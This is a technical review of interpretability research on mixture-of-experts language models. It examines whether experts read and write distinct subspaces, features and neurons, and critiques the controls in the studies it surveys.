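J₁ and J₂ both read only the first coordinate of the input. J₁ writes it to the first output coordinate and J₂ writes it to the second, so the cosine similarity between the flattened matrices is zero.

The spread of the values in Qwen1.5-MoE is consistent with something similar. Their standard deviation was about 0.023, far more than the 0.0005 expected for unrelated matrices. If every expert's average Jacobian shared one dominant reading direction and had a random writing direction in 2,048 dimensions, the standard deviation would be 1/√2048, or 0.022. Other arrangements would fit too, including a shared writing direction with separate reading directions. Comparing the Jacobians' main reading and writing directions separately would distinguish these cases.

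### Why one study stresses overlap and the other separation

The two studies differ in almost every choice that affects the result.

| | Tian and colleagues | Liu |
|---|---|---|
| Directions per expert | 128 | 5 |
| Use of gate weights | They weight each token's contribution to the covariance | They multiply the hidden state itself |
| Standard of comparison | Variation within one expert | Maximum possible distance |
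| Text | 8,192 records from four sources | Two corpora of over 16,000 tokens each |

Both studies measured layer 16 of Mixtral, though one may number the layers from zero and the other from one. Tian and colleagues report a chordal distance of 0.68, which corresponds to a mean squared cosine of about 0.53. Liu's geodesic distance of 2.51 can't be converted exactly to a chordal distance, because the result depends on how the five angles are spread. It would be 0.90 if all five angles are equal and about 0.72 if each is either 0 or 90 degrees, so the mean squared cosine is between roughly 0.19 and 0.49.

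The experts' five main directions overlap less than their 128 main directions, but neither set is close to orthogonal or identical across experts. Rank probably explains much of the difference, because experts that share directions can use them to different degrees, as in an earlier example. The two comparisons also differ in their text and in how they use the gate weights, so we can't say exactly how much rank contributes.

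The two studies found similar distances but drew different conclusions. Liu's distance is about 72% of the maximum, and Tian and colleagues' is 68% of theirs. Liu compares the distance with zero and with the maximum, and calls the subspaces distinct but partly overlapping. Tian and colleagues compare their distance of 0.68 with a variation of 0.88 inside a single expert, which makes the distance look small. Both descriptions fit the moderate version of the claim, in which experts have different but overlapping subspaces.

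### What the weights read

An expert may read only part of the hidden states it receives, depending on its neurons' reading directions. Huang and colleagues compared these directions in Qwen1.5-MoE, one of the models in Liu's study. They ranked each expert's input directions by how strongly the weights amplify them and divided the ranking into steps of 1%.

In the top 1% of directions, the average similarity between experts was about 0.7, and some pairs exceeded 0.9. In the lower-ranked groups, it was about 0.1. Random subspaces of that size would score roughly 0.15, so the weaker directions look no more alike than chance. But the method compares only directions with the same rank, so it misses a direction that two experts both read if it ranks in the top 3% for one and the top 10% for the other.

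The high similarity at the top doesn't contradict Liu's large distances, because the score reflects only the smallest angle, while Liu's measure combines all five angles.

Huang and colleagues attribute the shared directions to training. They found that the main directions of the hidden states were much the same from one text to another. Training adds multiples of hidden states to an expert's reading weights, so it pulls every expert's weights towards those common directions. Nearly all tokens activated the leading directions, and shuffling the tokens affected these directions more than the others, so Huang and colleagues suggest that the leading directions carry mainly syntax.

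At least one of these directions may simply be close to the average hidden state, which the method, as described, doesn't subtract. Such a direction would also respond to nearly every token. Repeating the comparison with the average removed would show whether the experts still share other strong reading directions.

### Controls that neither study includes

Neither Tian and colleagues nor Liu compared the experts with pseudo-experts, which is the most important gap in both studies. A simple control in Mixtral would be to divide the hidden states of layer 16 into eight clusters, assign each token to the two nearest, and measure the distances between the resulting subspaces. If these were also about 0.68 apart, there would be no reason to attribute the separation to the experts. This is plausible because a model with the clustering router that Ahrac and colleagues built predicted text almost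 as well as one with a learned router.

The same control would help with the two-by-two design. Clusters near the same token probably have similar subspaces, so a token's nearest clusters might also show a negative interaction. If they did, the interaction would reflect how hidden states are arranged, whether or not the model has experts.

Neither study measured the subspaces of the experts' outputs. Tian and colleagues point out that experts with overlapping inputs can still write in different directions. Liu's Jacobians combine reading and writing in a single number. Replacing all eight experts in one layer of Mixtral with copies of a single expert, while keeping the router, would not change the hidden states entering that layer, and therefore would not change any input distance that either study reports for it.

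## Do different experts write different features?

An expert's output depends on its weights as well as the tokens it receives, so outputs are a better place than inputs to look for representations of its own. Zhuo and colleagues studied outputs with the sparse autoencoders (SAEs) mentioned earlier, which they trained on layers 4, 30 and 46 of Qwen3-30B-A3B. *RouterInterp* also links latents to experts, but its latents describe hidden states before routing.

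### From contributions to dominant sets

Each latent has an *encoder vector* and a *decoder direction*. The latent's activation is the dot product of its encoder vector with the layer's output, plus a constant. The SAE keeps the 100 largest activations, multiplies each by its latent's decoder direction and adds the results to approximate the layer's output.

Because this dot product is linear, it splits exactly into one contribution per selected expert. Zhuo and colleagues build on this split in five steps.

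1. For each active latent on a token, compute each selected expert's contribution, gⱼ(e·uⱼ), where e is the latent's encoder vector. Set negative contributions to zero.
2. Divide each contribution by the total for that latent and token to get the expert's share.
3. Average the shares over the corpus, counting zero wherever the latent is inactive or the expert didn't run. Rescale the averages so that they sum to one over all 128 experts. The result is the expert's *contribution fraction* for the latent.
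4. If the fraction is at least 0.2, the expert *dominates* the latent. All the latents an expert dominates form its *dominant set*.
5. Link every expert to the latents in its set. These links form the *dominance graph*.

Suppose a latent is active on three tokens, and the router sends each token to two experts.

| Token | Contributions | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A: 3, B: 1 | A: 75%, B: 25% |
| 2 | A: 2, C: −1 | A: 100%, C: 0% |
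| 3 | A: 1, B: 1 | A: 50%, B: 50% |

The contribution fractions are 0.75 for A, 0.25 for B and 0 for C, so A and B both dominate the latent. Tokens where the latent is inactive don't change these fractions, because they lower every expert's average by the same factor.

A fraction of 0.2 can mean that an expert supplies a fifth of the activation every time, or all of it on a fifth of the tokens. The results therefore depend on the corpus. Suppose one latent responds to both French and German verbs, and one expert supplies the whole activation for French verbs while another does so for German verbs. If 90% of the verbs in the corpus are French, only the French expert dominates the latent, even though both experts write the feature.

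### Almost separate sets of latents

The *Jaccard overlap* of two dominant sets is the number of latents in both divided by the number in at least one. The table gives the main results for each layer.

| | Layer 4 | Layer 30 | Layer 46 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents with exactly one dominant expert | 57.4% | 62.1% | 56.7% |
| Latents with two | 32.5% | 23.0% | 36.0% |
| Latents with none | 7.0% | 13.6% | 3.7% |
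| Average size of a dominant set | 10,786 | 9,170 | 11,439 |
| Median Jaccard overlap | 0.00011 | 0.00010 | 0.00014 |
| Largest Jaccard overlap | 0.138 | 0.098 | 0.317 |
| Pairs of experts that share no latent | 37.8% | 40.5% | 37.5% |

Every expert dominates some latents, though one in layer 46 dominates only 83. The ten experts with the largest sets account for 20% to 30% of all links, compared with 7.8% if all sets were the same size.

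On average, an expert is the only dominant one for 46% to 59% of the latents in its set, depending on the layer, and it shares the rest with other experts. The median overlap between two experts is only 0.0001. The low average overlap mostly follows from having many experts and few dominant experts per latent. In layer 30, an average expert has 9,170 latents and 127 possible partners. If half of those latents are each shared with one other expert, it has about 36 in common with each partner on average, for an overlap of about 0.002, close to the reported mean of 0.0016.

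The median is more informative than the mean, which is over ten times higher because a few pairs share many latents. In layer 30, a tenth of the pairs account for 78.5% of all shared latents, while a typical pair shares only one or two.

These percentages also give every latent equal weight, however often it is active. With 100 active latents per token and about a million in total, an average latent is active on roughly one token in 10,500. If the more frequently active latents are also more likely to lack a dominant expert, the 13.6% of latents without one in layer 30 could account for a much larger share of all activations.

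### How much comes from the gate weights?

An expert with a larger gate weight tends to contribute more, so Zhuo and colleagues checked whether gating alone could explain the results. In layer 30, the contribution shares are more unequal than the gate weights. The largest share averages 0.512, compared with 0.231 for the largest gate weight. The third averages 0.115, compared with 0.137, and the eighth averages 0.005, compared with 0.074. Setting negative contributions to zero makes the shares somewhat more unequal, but it affects too few experts to be the main cause of this difference.

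The largest of the eight experts' shares averages 51% of the total, which is good evidence that the experts write different vectors for the same token. If the experts were identical copies, each one's share would equal its gate weight, and the largest would average 23.1%. Experts with unrelated random outputs would also have unequal shares, though. If the eight contributions were independent draws from an exponential distribution, for example, the largest would average 34%. The observed share is higher than that, and a comparison with untrained experts would show how much of it comes from training.

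The dominant sets are weaker evidence because experts that were identical copies could have them too. Suppose a Java expert has the largest gate weight whenever a latent for Java code is active. If that weight were at its average of 0.231, the expert would pass the threshold of 0.2 and dominate the latent, even if every other expert would have written the same vector. Its dominant set would then contain many Java latents only because of how the router sorted the tokens.

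Repeating the analysis with gate weights in place of contributions would control for this. If the resulting sets are much the same, the dominance graph mainly describes routing. Zhuo and colleagues compare only the average shares and gate weights by rank, not the sets.

They justify the threshold by comparing it with 1/128, or about 0.008, the fraction each expert would have if all contributed equally. Since only eight experts run on each token, 1/8 and the largest gate weight are fairer comparisons. They don't report results for other thresholds, although the overlap depends heavily on this choice. With a threshold above 0.5, a latent can have at most one dominant expert, so every overlap must be zero. With a threshold of 0.05, it can have up to 20. An expert with the second-largest gate weight on every token would have a fraction of about 0.185 in layer 30, just below their threshold.

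The study also lacks a shuffled-expert control, which would test whether the same expert contributes consistently. For each latent and token, the researcher randomly reassigns the eight contributions among the selected experts. The largest share on each token stays the same, but an expert that ran every time the latent was active would now have an average share of only 0.125. Most latents that are active on many tokens should therefore lose their dominant experts. Any dominant experts that remain would show how often dominance arises by chance, especially for rare latents. The real results would probably pass this test, but so would identical experts with consistent gate weights, so the study needs both controls.

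Zhuo and colleagues discard negative contributions because an expert that suppresses a latent strongly enough makes it inactive, so statistics based only on active latents would miss the strongest suppression. However, calculating the split for a random sample of latents on every token, including inactive ones, would show without that bias which experts suppress them.

### What the labelled experts write

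To find out what the latents represent, Zhuo and colleagues sampled up to 2,000 latents from each expert's dominant set in layer 30. For each latent, they gave GPT-5.5 ten passages that activate it (the five strongest and five chosen at random) and the words its decoder direction promotes or suppresses most. GPT-5.5 wrote a short explanation of each latent, then named each expert based on the words that recurred in the explanations of its latents.

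They tested four of the resulting themes by asking GPT-5.5 whether each explanation fits. The last column gives the result for 2,000 latents from the other 127 experts.

| Expert | Theme | Fits, this expert | Fits, other experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Java development | 86.7% | 1.9% |
| 57 | Front-end web development | 78.6% | 3.5% |
| 1 | Geometry | 78.1% | 2.0% |
| 76 | Arithmetic and polynomials | 59.1% | 6.7% |

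The differences between experts are large, and the themes are much narrower than "code" or "mathematics". Some experts combine unrelated subjects. The label for expert 72 is "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness", and expert 111 combines competitive programming in Python with Star Wars. The Superposed Specialisation Hypothesis predicts such mixtures.

The latents can reveal themes that are hard to see in the tokens routed to an expert. One latent in expert 72's set is active only at the "<=" sign in a binary search. The most common tokens sent to this expert include "the", "and" and "of". Even after Zhuo and colleagues removed these words and gave more weight to distinctive tokens, the algorithm theme was barely visible.

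GPT-5.5 also sorted the 128 labels into 11 domains. Computing has 28 experts, text form (punctuation, page layout and similar) has 21, and mathematics and reasoning has 20. In 19 of the 20 pairs with the most overlap, both experts are in the same domain, compared with 12.8% of all pairs. This is a useful check because the shared latents make up only about an eighth of a typical set in these pairs, which limits their effect on the labels.

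The theme test is limited because it covers only four experts and because each theme was tested on the same latents used to choose it. A stricter test would predict something new. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) labels each expert from the texts where it adds the longest vectors to the stream. A language model then has to use the label to tell ten texts where the expert was active from ten where other experts in the layer were. The labels for Qwen3's experts could be tested the same way.

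Readable explanations also don't prove that the SAE found the model's own features, because SAEs with largely random directions can score almost as well as trained ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found this even for single latents that pick out concepts such as sentiment. Repeating the dominance analysis with decoder directions frozen at random values would show how much of the separation depends on learned features.

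Zhuo and colleagues acknowledge that their SAEs are imperfect and that they studied only one model. The SAE for layer 30, the only layer with labelled experts, leaves 25.1% of the variance in the output unexplained, compared with 12.6% in layer 4 and 7.6% in layer 46. The unexplained part could include features that many experts share. Qwen3 has no shared experts, and its developers balanced the load across experts in a way meant to encourage specialisation, so features may be less separated between experts in other models.

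They suggest that computing and mathematics account for so many experts because the training data contain so much of both, but call this a conjecture because Qwen3's data are undisclosed. The SAEs' training data, a quarter of which came from a dataset of written-out reasoning, could also contribute. An SAE trained on more literature might learn more literary latents, which could change some experts' labels.

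### Separate latents can fill the same subspace

Two experts with no latents in common could still write to the same subspace, just as the two bases in an earlier example span the same plane.

In Qwen3, over a million decoder directions have to fit into 2,048 dimensions. Shi and colleagues give a lower limit on the overlap of d directions of length 1 in m dimensions:

Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)² ≥ d(d − m)/m, summed over all i ≠ j

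With d = 1,048,576 latents in m = 2,048 dimensions, one latent's squared cosines with all the others add up to at least 511 on average. If that overlap is spread evenly, each cosine is about 0.022, or an angle of 88.7 degrees. Any two latents can therefore be almost orthogonal even though large sets of them span the same space.

The average dominant set in layer 30 has 9,170 latents, over four times the number of dimensions in the residual stream. An expert's outputs span at most 768 dimensions, so on average it dominates about 12 latents for every dimension it can write to.

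This limit lets us test whether an expert writes a feature by itself. For each latent, we can measure the fraction of its decoder direction's squared length that lies within the dominant expert's output space. A random direction would average 768/2,048, or 37.5%. If the expert writes the feature by itself, and the SAE has found the feature's direction correctly, the figure should be close to 100%. A much lower figure would mean that the direction includes something other experts write.

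### When an SAE splits a shared feature

An SAE may also split a shared feature into separate latents for different experts, as in the earlier example of French and German verbs. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that splitting and related problems get worse as the dictionary grows. It cites a finding that when an SAE doubles in size, only a third of the larger SAE's latents represent new concepts.

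The SAE's limit on active latents encourages this. Suppose one expert writes "French" (1, 0, 0) and "verb" (0, 0, 1), and another writes "German" (0, 1, 0) and the same "verb". An SAE with one latent per feature needs two active latents for each verb, but an SAE with one latent for French verbs and another for German verbs needs only one. These SAEs can use only 100 latents per token, so combining language and verb in one latent lets the SAE use another latent for a different feature. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) makes a similar point with a toy model, in which a separate latent for the combination of two features always reduces the number of active latents.

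Each expert would then dominate its own verb latent. The two decoder directions, (1, 0, 1)/√2 and (0, 1, 1)/√2, would be 60 degrees apart, so they wouldn't look like copies of each other.

*Feature absorption* causes a different error, in which a general latent stops activating in cases that a more specific latent covers. For example, a latent for female names is inactive on "Lily" because that name has its own latent. *A is for Absorption* (2024) found higher rates of absorption in wider and sparser SAEs, which is a concern for SAEs with a million latents.

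An exact example from Shi and colleagues shows how absorption could lead us to attribute what one expert writes to another. Suppose expert A writes a general feature along w₁ and expert B writes a specific one along w₂, with the two directions orthogonal. With full absorption, the general latent has the encoder vector w₁ − w₂, and the specific latent has the encoder vector w₂ and the decoder direction w₁ + w₂.

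When both features are present with strength 1, the output is w₁ + w₂. The general latent's activation is 1 − 1 = 0, and the specific latent's is 1. Expert B supplies all of the specific latent's activation, because w₂·w₁ = 0. But w₁, which only expert A wrote, accounts for half of the squared length of that latent's decoder direction. The split of the activation is exact, but it depends on the encoder vector, so we can't use it to determine which experts wrote the decoder direction.

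Zhuo and colleagues list feature splitting and absorption among their limitations. They don't discuss the possibility that a feature shared by several experts is split into a separate one for each expert, which would make it look exclusive.

The same kind of error has occurred in comparisons of whole models. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied a *crosscoder*, a sparse dictionary shared by two models, in this case the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Many latents that seemed to exist only in the chat model represented something the base model had too. The main cause was a penalty on the length of the latents' directions, and replacing it with a rule that keeps only the largest activations mostly fixed the problem. Zhuo and colleagues also use such a rule, so that cause shouldn't apply, but their SAEs can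 still use fewer active latents by splitting shared features.

### Comparing directions and meanings

A researcher can look for split features by taking each latent in expert A's set and finding the closest decoder direction in expert B's set. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) describes cosine similarity to the nearest latent as a reasonable proxy for splitting, since latents that split a feature tend to point in similar directions.

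Mudide, Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders*, used this measure on SAEs that have their own experts and router. Between 5% and 10% of the decoder directions had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.9, compared with none in ordinary SAEs. For an SAE with 16 experts, they also averaged each latent's cosine with its nearest neighbour in another expert. The average for every pair of experts was higher than for random blocks of an ordinary SAE of the same size, where it was about 0.2. The duplication arises because each expert has to rebuild its inputs alone. The SAEs for Qwen3 don't have this restriction, so they may contain fewer copies.

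For Qwen3, the comparison should use random sets of latents from the same SAE, matched for size and for how often the latents are active. Random directions would be too lenient a baseline, because latents in a real SAE cluster more than random directions do. With a typical set of about 7,400 latents, the nearest random direction would have a cosine of only about 0.08.

The researcher should then compare what the neighbouring latents mean and consider subject words separately, because "French verbs" and "German verbs" are different explanations but may share a feature. The combinations would suggest the following.

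| Nearest directions | Meanings | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Closer than in random sets | The same | The SAE has copied one shared feature |
| Closer than in random sets | Different subjects, same role | The latents combine a shared feature with each expert's subject |
| No closer than in random sets | The same | The experts write one concept along different directions |
| No closer than in random sets | Different | The experts write different features, perhaps in the same subspace |

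The third result would be the best evidence that experts have representations of their own, since each expert would have a different direction for the same concept. Experts 57 and 69 would be a good first case. Both write JavaScript features, and they are one of the 20 pairs with the most overlap. Even so, no pair in layer 30 has a Jaccard overlap above 0.098, so most of their latents are separate. The comparison would show whether these separate latents are different features or two versions of the same ones.

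For the second result, one could train a further SAE on the decoder directions to look for shared parts. Shi and colleagues describe one for GPT-2 that had 2,304 latents and explained about 55% of the variance in 49,152 decoder directions, using about four latents for each. In the French and German example, a successful decomposition would recover "verb" as a part of both experts' latents.

Similar directions still don't show what two experts would write for the same token. A test that Minder and colleagues developed for crosscoders could be adapted to find out. For a latent that A dominates, with activation f and decoder direction v, the researcher runs A and B on the same tokens and computes

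ratio = Σ f(v·u_B) / Σ f(v·u_A), summed over the tokens

A ratio near zero means that B writes little along v when the latent is active, so the latent reflects something specific to A. A ratio near one means that B writes about as much along v as A does, so A dominates the latent only because of its gate weights or the tokens it receives.

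## Are neurons inside an expert less mixed than neurons in a dense model?

The latents of a sparse autoencoder depend partly on how researchers train it. An expert's neurons are part of the model itself, so they show more directly what the expert computes. Many neurons in dense models are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, while a *monosemantic* neuron responds to only one thing.

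Routing might make neurons less mixed. In dense toy models, Elhage and colleagues found that neurons shift from monosemantic to polysemantic as features become rarer. But a feature that is rare in the whole corpus can be common inside one expert. Suppose a feature is present on 1% of tokens, and the router sends all of those tokens to an expert that receives one in 16 of all tokens. The feature is then present on 16% of that expert's tokens.

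### Toy experts with ten dimensions each

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, extended the dense toy models to experts. The input x is a list of numbers, one per feature, many of them zero. Each selected expert compresses x with its own matrix W and then tries to rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Because h is shorter than x, the expert has to drop some features or store them in superposition. Each column wᵢ of W is the direction in which the expert stores feature i. The share of a dimension that the feature gets is

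Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (ŵᵢ·wⱼ)², summed over all features j, including i

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length 1. In the earlier pentagon, the squared cosines between one feature and all five add up to 2.5, so each feature gets 0.4 of a dimension. A feature whose direction is orthogonal to all the others gets 1, which means that it has a dimension to itself.

In one experiment, the inputs had 100 features, and each model had 10 experts with 10 dimensions each. Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 models from random starting weights, which gave 1,000 experts. They trained another 100 models whose routers started out assigning particular features to each expert.

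| Features with a dimension to themselves | Experts, random start | Experts, assigned start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 461 | 335 |
| 1 | 387 | 382 |
| 2 | 138 | 227 |
| 3 | 13 | 47 |
| 4 or more | 1 | 9 |

With a random start, experts had an average of 0.7 such features each for their 10 dimensions, and almost half had none. The paper doesn't give the cut-off for counting a feature, so these numbers could change with a different cut-off.

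Inputs were more likely to be routed to an expert if they contained a feature that the expert stored cleanly. In the randomly initialized models, an expert with one such feature received 9.6% of all inputs, 17.9% of inputs that contained the feature, and 67.2% of inputs that contained only that feature.

A separate experiment compared a dense model with MoE models of equal total size. The dense model packed more features into each dimension, and features per dimension fell as the number of experts rose. The formula used may exaggerate this trend. It averages features per dimension over experts, weighted by how much the model uses each one, and then divides by k, the number of experts selected per input. The paper describes the weights both as probabilities of use, which would add up to k, and as average gate weights, which add up to 1. If they are gate weights, dividing by k would make the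 score of the model with 20 experts and k = 5 a fifth of what it should be. The dense model also reconstructed the inputs more accurately, so its superposition had a benefit.

Chaudhari and colleagues call features "monosemantic" when they have little interference, even if no neuron is specific to them. For example, two features stored along (1, 1) and (1, −1) each have a full dimension, so they don't interfere, but both neurons respond to both features. The toy experts have separate hidden dimensions by construction, but they all write to the same 100 outputs, so two experts that store the same feature write it to the same output.

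### Probing one neuron at a time

*The Expert Strikes Back*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested neurons in real language models. It used *k-sparse probing*, a method from *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023).

1. Collect tokens that have a certain property, such as being part of a LaTeX superscript, and tokens that don't.
2. For each neuron, calculate the difference between its average activations on the two groups.
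3. Keep the k neurons with the largest differences, whatever their sign.
4. Train a simple classifier on those k activations alone, and test it on new tokens.

If the classifier works well with k = 1, a single neuron is enough to detect the property. If it works well only with k = 64, the information is spread over many neurons.

The study tested 58 properties in six MoE models and six dense ones. The properties covered parts of speech, LaTeX, code, and surface features of text such as capital letters. It paired MoE and dense models with similar numbers of active parameters, from the same family where possible. For each property and each k, it compared the best layer of the dense model with the best expert anywhere in the MoE model.

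Experts scored higher in every pair, and the gap was largest at k = 1, where the experts often came close to a perfect F1 score. OLMoE-1B-7B also scored higher than OLMo-7B, a dense model of similar total size but with seven times as many active parameters.

The advantage was larger in models with sparser routing. Mixtral, which uses 25% of its experts per token, beat its dense counterparts but scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses about 6%. The study concludes that sparse routing, more than size, makes neurons less polysemantic.

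### Are the models really matched?

Matching active parameters doesn't match the number of neurons the search can choose from. The study's list of models gives the following totals.

| Model | Type | Layers or experts to choose from | Neurons searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Dense | 16 | 131,072 |
| OLMo-7B | Dense | 32 | 352,256 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | MoE | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| Qwen3-4B | Dense | 36 | 350,208 |
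| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MoE | 6,144 | 4,718,592 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | MoE | 256 | 3,670,016 |

OLMoE has eight times as many neurons as OLMo-1B and three times as many as OLMo-7B. Even if the neurons in both kinds of model were equally mixed, a search through more neurons would be more likely to find an unusually clean one. The widths also differ: an OLMoE expert has 1,024 neurons, while a layer of OLMo-1B has 8,192. The study doesn't report whether the models' training data was matched.

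A larger search is also more likely to produce a high score by chance. The reported scores come from held-out tokens, but the study appears to choose the best expert by those same scores. It starts with 5,000 tokens per property, and each expert's classifier uses only the tokens routed to that expert. With even routing, a Qwen3 expert would keep about 312 tokens, including 78 for testing. If every classifier guessed at random, the best of 6,144 would get about 71% right, while the best of the 36 layers in Qwen3-4B, tested on 1,250 tokens, would get about 53%.

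An uneven mix of tokens could explain near-perfect scores, though luck can't. Half of the 5,000 tokens have the property, but the study describes no rebalancing after selecting the tokens that reach an expert. If 95% of those tokens have the property, a classifier that always answers "yes" has an F1 of 0.97 without using any neuron, compared with 0.67 on the balanced tokens of a dense model. Picking the best expert would favor such uneven sets. Models with more experts have more chances to produce one, so this could also contribute to the trend with sparser routing.

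*Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) avoids the problem of uneven sets by using balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on positive and negative tokens, so always answering "yes" scores 50%. Its 20 concepts were user preferences, such as a formal or casual style. Experts in OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral still beat dense models with similar active parameters, including at k = 1, so uneven sets are probably not the whole explanation. But Islam and colleagues also chose the best expert on the test tokens, and two of their three comparisons pair models from different families or generations.

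Even with balanced scoring, the router can make a neuron look less mixed than it is. Suppose a neuron responds to the word "for" and is scored as a detector of loops in code. On 100 loops and 300 ordinary English uses of "for", it has an F1 of 0.40. If the router sends only the code to this expert, the same neuron has an F1 of 1. The study allows this filtering because its aim is to describe what a neuron does on the tokens its expert receives. That aim is reasonable, but it introduces a selection effect into the comparison with a dense model.

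A fairer comparison would choose the expert on one set of tokens and score it on another. It would then probe the dense model on the same tokens that reached the chosen expert. If the dense model then scored as well as the expert, the router's sorting would explain the expert's advantage. The comparison should also search a similar number of neurons in each model, for instance by searching only a random subset of the MoE model's experts.

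### Labels and scores for whole experts

*The Expert Strikes Back* then treats the whole expert as the unit of analysis. It labelled every expert in eight layers of OLMoE, three of Qwen3-30B-A3B and three of ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B, using the method and test described earlier. Most labels had F1 scores above 0.8. Many describe narrow tasks, such as closing brackets in LaTeX or completing terms from role-playing games.

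These tidy labels can hide an expert's other uses because each comes from only 20 of the expert's strongest texts, so they may not conflict with the unrelated topics that *RouterInterp* found within experts. One of the labelling study's own failures was to describe an OLMoE expert as completing abbreviations because 11 of the 20 texts contained "i.e.". In the other texts, the expert completed file paths, web addresses and words such as "jungle".

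The study also tested the labels of 30 OLMoE experts on new prompts. On prompts that fitted its label, the expert was usually the largest contributor to the expected word or among the top eight. Being in the top eight is weak evidence, because OLMoE runs only eight experts per token. On prompts written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time, less often than the 87.5% expected if it picked 8 of the 64 experts at random. The better evidence is that the router consistently selected the experts on their own prompts.

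To measure specialisation without labels, the study divides the vocabulary into groups of similar tokens. It then compares how often each group occurs for one expert with the average for its layer. The *specialisation score* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions:

S = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), with M = (P + Q)/2

P is the expert's distribution, Q is the layer's, and KL(P‖M) is the sum of P log₂(P/M) over the groups. The score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they share no group. From this score, the study subtracts the score that an expert would get if it received the same number of tokens at random.

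It calculates one score for the tokens an expert receives and another for the tokens its output promotes. The table gives scores for three OLMoE experts, with the vocabulary divided into 10 groups and then into 5,000.

| Expert | Tokens received, 10 and 5,000 groups | Tokens promoted, 10 and 5,000 groups |
|---|---|---|
| LaTeX brackets (layer 15) | 0.012, 0.065 | 0.049, 0.349 |
| Role-playing games (layer 14) | 0.028, 0.102 | 0.106, 0.417 |
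| Parts of non-Western names (layer 9) | 0.112, 0.176 | 0.033, 0.130 |

In late layers, the scores for promoted tokens were far higher with 5,000 groups than with 10. The study cites this as evidence that experts perform narrow tasks and don't specialise in broad domains. But finer groups tend to raise any expert's score. Suppose a layer promotes brackets, digits, verbs and names equally often, and one expert promotes only brackets. That expert's score is 0.55 with these four groups. If we merge them into symbols and words, the score falls to 0.31, although the expert hasn't changed.

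The contrast between the tokens an expert receives and the tokens it promotes is more useful for judging whether experts have separate representations. The LaTeX expert receives a fairly typical mix of tokens but promotes an unusual mix. This suggests that its output is distinctive, but the score counts only which tokens the expert receives, not the text around them. This expert runs mostly inside dense mathematical notation, where another expert might also promote closing brackets. Running a different expert on the same tokens would test this.

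### Domain neurons across expert boundaries

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, asked which neurons matter for a domain, such as code or medicine, and which experts contain them. A neuron's activation alone doesn't show how much it adds to the residual stream. Its gate weight and the length of its writing column matter too. They define the importance of neuron i in expert e as

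I = √(Σ (gₑ(t) aᵢ(t))²) · ‖wᵢ‖, summed over the domain's tokens t

where gₑ(t) is the expert's gate weight, aᵢ(t) is the neuron's activation and wᵢ is its writing column. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 on two tokens, with gate weights of 0.5 and 0.25, and a column of length 3. It adds vectors of length 3 and 1.5, so its importance is √(9 + 2.25), or 3.35.

They tested six MoE models on nine groups of text. Five groups covered chat, code, mathematics, medicine and Chinese, and the other four were multiple-choice questions in each of those subjects except code. For each group and layer, they selected the most important 6.25% of neurons. They compared these selections between two separate samples of the same group, and between different groups. The table shows the results for two of the models.

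| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen1.5-MoE |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between samples of the same group | 66.1% | 57.8% |
| Expected from the number selected in each expert | 37.7% | 17.7% |
| Overlap between different groups | 16.3% | 15.2% |
| Largest overlap possible with the numbers in each expert | 28.9% | 48.5% |
| Selected neurons in the top 10% of experts | 67.2% | 42.5% |

Random selections would overlap by 6.25%. The second row gives the overlap if each expert kept its number of selected neurons but they were chosen at random within the expert. The real overlap is much higher, so the same neurons recur across domains as well as the same experts. The fourth row gives the overlap if each expert ranked its neurons in the same order for every domain. The real overlap is well below that, so an expert uses partly different neurons for different domains.

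This helps explain why experts can look both specialised and mixed. In Qwen3, an average of 38% of the neurons selected for a group were not selected for any other. About 16% of the experts held 83% of these exclusive neurons. On new text, those experts received 40% of the group's expert assignments and 14% of the other groups' assignments, but they also contained neurons that mattered for other domains.

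Part of the concentration comes from how often experts run, because the importance score adds up over tokens. When Zhou and colleagues measured importance per processed token, the share in Qwen3's top 10% of experts fell from 67% to 41%. The overlap between samples fell to 49% within the same group and rose to 21% across different groups, so the domain pattern is weaker on this measure but still clear.

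Differences in vocabulary explain some, but not most, of the gap between same-domain and cross-domain overlap. Zhou and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the 6 to 11 kinds of token that appeared in every sample. Cross-domain overlap rose in all six models, but the gap kept 74% to 91% of its original size. The same token can therefore activate different neurons in different contexts.

The study doesn't include a dense model, so it can't show whether neurons in experts are less mixed than neurons in dense layers. A neuron can also be important for a domain without being specific to it. One that matters for mathematics could respond strongly to equations, dates and prices. Applying the same measure to a dense model, with the gate weight set to 1, would show how much of the domain pattern depends on routing.

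### A specific neuron can write in a shared direction

Even if experts have less mixed neurons, they could still lack sub-bases of their own. For example, one expert might have a neuron that responds only to French verbs, and another might have a neuron that responds only to German verbs. Each neuron is perfectly specific, but both could write along the same direction, such as (1, 0, 0).

Conversely, two experts could have disjoint output subspaces even if all their neurons are mixed. For example, one expert's neurons might all respond to both C code and spices but write only along the first two axes, while the other expert's equally mixed neurons write only along the next two.

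None of these neuron measurements distinguishes the two cases. A k-sparse probe uses only neurons' activations, which show when a neuron responds but not the direction it writes in. Zhou and colleagues' importance score includes the length of a neuron's writing column but ignores its direction. If two neurons in different experts had identical writing columns, their analysis would count them as separate. *The Expert Strikes Back* acknowledges that superposition between experts is possible.

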